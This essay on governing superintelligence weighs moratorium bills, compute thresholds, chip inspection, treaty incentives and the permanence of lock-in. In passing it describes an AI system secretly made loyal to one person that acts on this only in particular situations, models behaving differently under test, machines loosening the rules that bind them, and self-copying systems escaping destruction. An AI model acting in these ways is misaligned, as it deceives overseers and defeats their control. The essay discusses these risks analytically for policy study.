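Some heads of laboratories say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in February. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Evaluators inside a company can warn the public about a dangerous system,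 but they cannot slow a competitor. Amodei's proposal concerns the speed of development, whereas Sanders and Casar want development to stop at a particular level of ability.

Companies have voluntarily paused some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Late in September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

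OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work when Sanders's office complained on 3 September that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to stop if development became unsafe. The complaint was too harsh, but each company had reacted to an incident and decided for itself when to start again. Competition also weakens such promises. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

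### A threshold that inspectors can measure

An international limit needs a rule that inspectors can check without having to agree on what intelligence is. Computing power is the usual choice. For a typical language model,

training operations = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion such values and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. The developer can work this out before starting, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips and the time they run.

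An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 10,000 chips or more than nine months on 1,000.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model of a given ability was halving about every eight months. After four years at that rate, the requirement would be 64 times smaller, and about 50 chips could do in three months what had taken 10,000 chips one month. A government could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would soon be licensing universities and small firms. The threshold also misses abilities that a developer adds by letting a model reason for longer or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

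LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends that a capable body regularly update which models a law covers, and that legislators pair computing thresholds with other tools. According to CongressDocket, the rival Senate bill sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, which Congress must approve. Requiring a vote in Congress protects companies from arbitrary changes but could be too slow for a technology that changes within months.

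Sanders had proposed a simpler rule in March, in a bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors could use satellite images to spot building sites. But the rule would also stop data centres meant for harmless work, and companies could still train dangerous systems in existing ones.

### Counting chips and reading their logs

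In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect AI training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Developers would keep an account of the whole training run, and inspectors would check the chips' records against that account. Governments would also track chips from the factory to the data centre, so that owners could not simply hide some.

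Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in an illegal run and inspectors chose k chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 per cent of chips have been used to break the rules, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the records have not been falsified and that inspectors can reach every chip.

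Undeclared chips are a more serious problem. If a treaty covered 10 million chips and its register was 99 per cent complete, the 100,000 missing chips could together perform 10^25 operations in three days. Large sites are hard to conceal, and Epoch AI put the largest at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. But a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 15 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. Inspectors would have to find such a site through purchase records, informants or intelligence agencies.

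Chip manufacture is easier to monitor, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. This concentration gives a few governments unusual influence over everyone else's supply. It also gives China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which could reduce the share of chip production that a treaty can control.

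Weak inspection has failed badly before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

### Nuclear weapons as a test

Nuclear arms control shows that an imperfect limit can still do a lot of good. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb and accepted inspections. A similar treaty might give countries access to approved AI systems if they let inspectors into their data centres.

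The nuclear system survived some serious failures. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A single failure of a ban on superintelligence could be worse, because one superintelligence might take over the world, which one more country with a few bombs could not do. The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the most powerful countries first, because they are the most likely to build one.

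A government can lock up uranium, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it as fast as a computer can transfer the file. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could also act on plans of its own. The Sanders-Casar bill would require destroying a superintelligence, but that might fail if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

Governments would also have to respond to a breach much faster than under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. That agreement aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy and sanctions. A country with 100,000 declared chips could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Governments would need to agree in advance what they would do on the first day, such as halting deliveries of chips and spare parts. Spreading the permitted chips over several countries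 would also help, because no single government could then seize them all.

Force is a dangerous last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks to dominate the world through AI. This would require no treaty, but it would give states a reason to hide their projects underground. A mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also start a nuclear war, which arms control is meant to prevent.

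### Why a rival might join

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. If he is right, a rival has little reason to stop developing it, but that changes if the winner might lose control of what it has built.

Suppose a government values a joint pause at 3, winning the race at 5 and a loss of control by anyone at −10. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control. Racing while the rival pauses is then worth

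5 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 5 − 15q,

which is less than 3 when q is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent. A government that put the danger higher than this would prefer the joint pause even if it was sure to win. Researchers' median answer to AI Impacts' latest question about a similar disaster is below 13 per cent and their mean answer is above it, so well-informed governments could also disagree.

The payoffs are invented, but they show why shared evidence of danger could partly replace enforcement. Some enforcement would still be needed, because a government that thinks its rival is secretly racing may decide to race too, in case it can at least win. This is another stag hunt, in which each side needs to see that the other has stopped. Joint experiments on loss of control could raise both governments' estimates of q, while inspections would reassure each that the other was keeping its word.

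### What governments have agreed

On 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. Neither government has announced a limit on the AI systems it may build. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

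Cold War arms control also began with modest steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban the same year. It covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. They did not limit missile launchers until 1972. AI negotiators could begin with the largest data centres and leave smaller ones until inspection improves, though nine years would be a very long wait at the present rate of AI progress.

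US domestic policy is voluntary. An executive order in June invited developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No court can enforce these promises. An auditor could still be useful if it published its findings, because legislators would then have evidence they now lack.

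The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so a company that trained a superintelligence elsewhere and used it only in its own laboratory might largely escape them.

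### The case against limits

Opponents point first to the benefits people would lose. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects medical breakthroughs to continue. But the most capable general systems might produce more of them. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. A reduction that small is plausible to anyone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, but less so to someone who thinks the danger negligible or expects people to waste the extra year.

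A pause in one country could also help a less careful rival. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called a moratorium on data centres "idiocy" in March because he expected China to move ahead. As a hypothetical example, a pause might cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent if it holds until safety research catches up, but raise it to 30 per cent if a reckless rival uses the time to get ahead. The pause would then lower the overall risk only if it had a better than even chance of holding. Warner's objection is therefore strong against a long American pause with no inspection abroad, but weaker against a short one, because a country with a clear lead can wait a few months and still be ahead. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, has declined to endorse the ban and wants an enforceable, verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi.

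Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department with power over every advanced system would invite political abuse. A president could grant charters to friendly companies and refuse them to critics. Worse, officials might secretly keep a banned system for the government's own use, which could give a few people more power than any company has now. Published decisions and appeals to independent courts would reduce the risk of favouritism. To guard against officials secretly keeping a system, foreign witnesses could watch them destroy it, as American and Soviet inspectors watched each other destroy missiles after 1987. Without a regulator, the same power would go to whichever company succeeded first.

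Some opponents doubt that the danger is real. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, says that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September. Some AI company employees have endorsed the bill, which fits poorly with the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, works on safety at OpenAI, and the bill would halt much of the company's research.

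If LeCun is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm for now, because nobody could build one with current methods. The pause on systems above 10^25 operations would do much more harm, because it would stop useful models that posed no such threat. Someone who shares his doubts therefore has good reason to oppose the pause but little reason to oppose the permanent ban.

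## How an outcome becomes permanent, and how long law can still change it

A treaty on superintelligence would do little for people in the year 3000 if it lapsed in 2050. The robots-alone future and the shared society are both lasting states by definition, so each depends on lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that stays very hard to reverse for centuries or longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to keep an institution and its aims intact for millions of years. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) builds on their work and adds that a society can be locked in even if its rulers are free to change it, because they may never want to.

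### What could make an outcome permanent

Human extinction is the simplest case, since no later law or protest could undo it. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. But that civilisation would not be human, and machines that already controlled the planet might never let it develop. Machines could perhaps recreate people from stored DNA, but only the machines could decide to do it.

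An outcome could also become permanent if nobody could overthrow the government behind it. Past governments have usually fallen because of invasion, revolt, the death of a leader or upheaval from new technology. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich", for example, fell to invasion after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government could escape all these dangers if it had machines that reliably obeyed it. It would have no foreign enemies, and machines would replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise join a coup. It could eventually afford to have machines watch everyone. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. If prices fell tenfold in each of the next two decades, that would drop below $900 a year.

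MacAskill describes how machines could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its founders would train an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to uphold it, then put the police and armed forces under the AGI's command. They would store copies of the original AGI in many places. Later versions might change as they learned, so the system would regularly restart the original to check them. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military machines would uphold it.

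Such a guardian is only as trustworthy as its training. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of routes to lock-in by the founder of Formation Research, describes a scenario in which someone secretly makes a widely used AI system loyal to them. The system passes ordinary tests because it acts on that loyalty only in particular situations. If it were later used to enforce a constitution, it would keep that person in power regardless of what the constitution said.

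Early claims in space could last even without a world government, because MacAskill argues that whoever settles star systems first can keep them if they are much easier to defend than to attack. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. An auction of these systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, while a first-come rule would favour whoever launched first, probably machines or their owners. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but the law would have to control launches to have any effect. A court on Earth would learn of a breach 100 light years away a century late, and its order would take another century to arrive.

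### The arithmetic of lasting

If an arrangement has the same chance h of ending every year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − h)^n.

An outcome with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. For even odds of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.007 per cent, or one in 14,000.

Human institutions come nowhere near that. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of all national constitutions last no more than about 19 years, which implies about a 3.6 per cent chance of ending each year. The table compares this with some treaties and with some entrenched clauses, which a constitution puts beyond ordinary amendment.

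| Arrangement | Years | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical national constitution | 19 | Replaced |
| US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | 31 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Honduran ban on re-electing presidents, 1982 | 33 | The Supreme Court set it aside in 2015 |
| French ban on abolishing the republic, 1884 | 56 | The Vichy regime ignored it in 1940; later constitutions restored it |
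| Antarctic Treaty, 1961 | 65 | In force |
| German clause protecting human dignity and federalism, 1949 | 77 | In force |
| US Constitution, 1789 | 237 | In force, with 27 amendments |
| Anglo-Portuguese alliance, 1386 | 640 | In force, despite a break of 60 years |

Apart from the typical constitution, these cases are well known, the oldest partly because they survived. Even an arrangement with a 50 per cent chance of lasting 640 years would have a 0.11 per cent chance of ending each year, about 16 times too high for a 50 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The failures also show that the wording of a rule can do little by itself. Soldiers, judges and signatories have all ended rules that were meant to last, and machine enforcers might be able to stop all three groups.

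### What machines would change in that number

A government's yearly chance of falling is roughly the sum of several separate dangers. Suppose that each year it faces a 2 per cent chance of falling to revolt, 1 per cent from the death of its leaders, 1 per cent from foreign powers and 0.5 per cent from its own mistakes. Its chance of lasting a century is then 1 per cent. If loyal, ageless machines removed the dangers of revolt and death, that chance would rise to 22 per cent, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be practically zero. For a government to last that long, every serious danger would have to fall to almost nothing.

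Ending ageing might do little to make a regime permanent. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people didn't age. But Bryan Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Natural disasters are a minor threat to a civilisation's survival. One estimate puts the chance that they will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at one in 10,000 per century. If that were the only danger, a civilisation would have even odds of lasting almost 700,000 years.

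It is harder to judge whether the machines themselves would keep their aims. Computers can copy data almost perfectly, but an AI that learns may still change its aims. One remedy is to restart several copies of the original AI and follow the majority. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, most of them would go wrong in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. But copies of one model share its flaws. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a single persuasive argument would mislead all five, the arrangement would have a 50 per cent chance of failing within about 700 years.

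In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson doubts that machines' aims would stay stable. He points out that firms, cities and software do not die of old age either, yet their values change, and software "consistently rots". He also doubts that one power would get far enough ahead to take over the world. Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer. Unlike a firm, a machine institution could bring back its founders as they were on the first day. If change seemed dangerous enough, it could also keep its machines away from unsettling ideas or halt technological progress altogether.

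That makes lock-in on Earth more believable, but only for rulers who would accept stagnation and had no rival left to overtake them. Finnveden and colleagues admit they cannot rule out every source of drift, and they mostly claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this is the most important century, but he conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

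Very long survival remains plausible even when the yearly chance of ending is uncertain. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the 0.001 per cent case.

A regime could also start out fragile and become stronger. MacAskill imagines a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten terms, each twice as long as the last, would add up to 10,230 years. If the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term, it would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long.

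### Why a shared society is harder to keep

A robots-alone future could survive any number of revolutions among the machines, because no people would be there to benefit from them. To last, a shared society has to avoid human extinction in every century and preserve people's influence.

If a shared society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending in human extinction, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. If people halved the yearly danger every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82 per cent. Coexistence therefore has to keep getting safer for people to survive in the long run, but machines may become less helpful once people can no longer penalise them.

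### Acting early without fixing the wrong rule

This is a reason to entrench some protections early, but early rules can be bad. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Norway's 1814 constitution excluded Jews from the country until parliament repealed the clause in 1851. Later politicians in both countries could remove these rules because they did not share all the values of the people who wrote them.

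Machines could end this kind of correction. MacAskill expects designers to choose the preferences of future AI systems, and perhaps eventually of children. A dictator who could do this would not need to spy on the population, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. Even a democracy might make its present morality permanent by raising every new mind to agree with it.

MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself lock them in. His objection is strong against a world government with a broad duty to improve morality, but weaker against a narrow treaty that several powers enforce and can leave.

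Whether to wait before making a permanent rule depends on how fast people are losing the power to make one. Suppose a permanent rule written today has an 80 per cent chance of being a good one, and 20 years of study would raise that to 95 per cent. Waiting is better only if the chance of losing the power to make rules in the meantime is below about 16 per cent. A provisional rule avoids much of this trade-off, as long as people keep the power to revise it.

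Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A constitution could entrench people's rights to exist and to vote, and their command over machine police and soldiers. It could also forbid anyone to design voters' opinions, since a right to amend the constitution is useless if the government can choose what people want. Computing thresholds, tax rates and the legal status of machines are better left to ordinary laws with compulsory reviews, like the reviews suggested for the personhood bans.

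### When machines write and enforce the law

A constitution can lose its effect without a change in its wording if machines write and interpret the laws made under it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt expects AI agents to draft and enforce rules and to use contracts and courts for their own purposes. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Anthropic lists several Claude models as co-authors of the document it calls Claude's constitution, which guides how Claude behaves.

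Kolt points out that a machine with influence over the rules that bind it could loosen them, for example by drafting lenient regulations on online payments by AI agents. Most agents will probably run on a few models, so the agent that drafts a law and the agent that judges it may miss the same problems. A court would then be a poor check on the legislature even if both followed the correct procedure. Machines could also change rules faster than people can learn them, or require precautions that only another machine could take.

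Enforcement could become so thorough that bad rules last longer, along with good ones. Today the authorities miss most minor offences, which leaves people room to disobey an unjust law and show others what is wrong with it. Kolt warns that perfect enforcement might end civil disobedience, and that people who challenge a law might be punished before a court can hear them.

### Machines built to obey the law

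Punishment may not control superhuman machines. Kolt notes that people might be unable to disable or destroy them, and that nobody knows whether the threat of this would influence them. Developers also have little reason to build in penalties that would lose them business. He therefore turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that people in a working legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct, rather than merely predicting when they will be punished.

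*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, whether or not the agents are legal persons. Developers could train them to refuse anything that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did it. An agent that also followed the purpose of the law would be safer still, because one that followed only the letter could exploit loopholes. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines telling an AI that knows every financial regulation to make as much profit as it legally can, and expects it to find loopholes that no human would notice.

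Researchers have begun to test whether agents commit insider trading, produce deceptive marketing or infringe copyright. Kolt reports that telling an agent to obey the law sometimes helps. But models often recognise tests and behave differently in them, and a superintelligence might break the law in ways that inspectors could not detect. He adds that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in Claude's constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that in principle every AI model's constitution could begin with the same overriding section. A legislature could require such a section and include obedience to the law in it.

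If machines are built to obey current law rather than to guard a fixed text, their duties change when parliament amends the law, so people can correct their mistakes. But the machines would also follow bad laws. In 1933, after Communist deputies had been arrested, the German parliament voted to let Hitler legislate without it, and most officials treated the result as valid. The machines would need instructions on when to regard a change in the law as illegitimate, and whoever wrote those instructions would have great power.

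Existing laws may also fit new machines poorly. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Even agents that obeyed every existing law could cause serious harm through billions of small decisions. Kolt concedes that the law has a mixed record with corporations, which have long had superhuman abilities and have helped shape the rules that govern them.

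### The argument that law helps to displace people

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that the law is helping to create a power it cannot control. Companies first use the law to protect their investments and defend their collection of training data, a practice he calls "venture legalism". The resulting systems then make decisions that no legal person has made. He argues that the law cannot classify these decisions as either legal or illegal, a condition he calls "a-legality". His example is AI agents that manage money by themselves on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that no single authority controls. In his account, the investments that the law protects are a bet that human labour will lose its value.

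Veitch does not expect legislation to solve the problem, because modern law protects the property rights that give companies their power. He points out that a country can respect the rule of law and still authorise arbitrary power. Until the 1990s, for example, English law let a husband rape his wife without punishment. The European Union's AI Act is strict but excludes military and national security uses.

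His claim that law cannot constrain autonomous machines at all is too strong. Governments can make a dam's owner repair it without deciding whether the dam is guilty, and they have restricted child labour and pollution while keeping private property. Veitch compares applying the law to an AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but an AI can read the statute, and Kolt reports that it sometimes behaves better when told to obey the law. Agents on a blockchain are a harder case because they may have no owner to sue. They still need computers and electricity, which governments can cut off for as long as people control the power supply.

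Veitch is more convincing about who benefits from the law by default. A company can replace its staff with machines under existing law, but people who want to keep their jobs or their share of the income need new law. If a legislature cannot agree, displacement continues, so doing nothing also locks in a rule early.

### How long the law has left

In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of his argument, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI progress becomes explosive within ten years. He also thinks that about a third of the variance in how well the long-term future could go will disappear this century. According to a comment on the summary, the future could also become fixed without anyone seizing power. Technology, economic growth and population changes drive much social change, so institutions may keep whatever form they have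 when these slow down.

Law can still change the outcome as long as someone can make machines or their owners comply. If Cotra is right that machines are more likely than not to be self-sufficient within ten years, people may lose their strongest physical means of enforcing compliance by about 2036. Lee's median estimate of 50 years would give them until about 2076. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than eight years from the 1961 United Nations resolution that called for it to its entry into force in 1970. The main treaty on the law of the sea took 21 years from the opening of negotiations to its entry into force. A treaty that slow would come far too late on Cotra's timetable, but well in time on Lee's.

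National law could lose its power to change the outcome before these dates. A government with automated police might be impossible to remove even while its power stations and chip plants still needed thousands of workers, because the police could force those workers to keep working. A parliament that wants to keep its authority should therefore decide who can command the automated police, and who can switch them off, before the government buys them.
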